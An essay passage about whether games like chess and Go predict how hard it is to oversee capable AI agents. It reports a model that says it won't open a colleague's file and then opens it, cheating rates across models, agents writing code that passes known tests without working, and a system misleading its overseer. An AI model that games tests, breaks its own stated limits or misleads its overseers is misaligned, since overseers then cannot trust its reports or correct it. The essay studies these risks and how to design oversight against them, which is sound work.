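The engineer can also ask an agent for its reasons, which an ordinary engine can't give. But a stated reason may have little to do with what the agent does. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, but opened the file in its next action. Reasons are most useful when they lead to something the engineer can check, so "The totals match last year's" helps her more than a persuasive account of the design.

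Work outside games is often easier to test in parts. A player can't test a chess move this way, because its value depends on the whole position and on every later reply. An engineer checking payroll software written by an AI agent can test overtime, pensions and tax separately. These tests can miss errors in how the parts work together, and an agent that knows the tests may write software that passes them without working properly. The engineer therefore also needs to run the complete program on cases the agent hasn't seen.

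Lee Sedol had no say in how DeepMind built AlphaGo, but developers and customers can change an AI system's training, instructions or access before anyone has to oversee it. When Phan and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to do its own work, its average cheating score across ten kinds of task fell from 47% to 4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 75% to 80% with the same instruction, so instructions alone are not a reliable safeguard. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the overseen system does. Limiting an agent's access is a simple way to give the overseer that initial advantage.

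### Do games make oversight look too easy or too hard?

Games may well understate how hard it is to oversee a stronger AI system. Chess and Go players have years of feedback, complete information and a small set of legal moves, and they still misjudge stronger opponents. AlphaGo misled expert commentators even though nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. A capable system trying to mislead its overseer could choose when to do so and how to explain its actions. Researchers can also identify an overseer's mistakes after a game, but if an expert approves a poor research plan and her colleagues agree, the error may never be discovered.

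The opposite argument is that the gap between humans and AI is smaller outside games. Stockfish is far stronger than any human at the only skill that counts in chess, while AI systems are still uneven at real work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. People who do a job themselves can often see what is wrong with such work, though this advantage may not last because models are improving quickly.

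Checking work can be much easier than doing it, which is a more lasting reason for optimism. In chess, judging a move takes nearly the same skill as finding one, because both depend on what happens later. But the engineer might need months to write the payroll software and only an afternoon to compare its output with last year's payslips. She can do that however capable the agent is, as long as the payslips are correct and the agent can't alter them.

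How well the games predict an engineer's success at overseeing an AI depends on how much of its work she can check directly. They make oversight look harder than it is for payroll totals, and probably easier than it is for a choice between two research proposals, where even experts disagree and the result may take years to arrive. Most large projects involve both kinds of decision. The engineer can confirm that payroll software pays everyone correctly today, but judging whether its design will cope with the next change in tax law is more like judging a quiet move in the middlegame.
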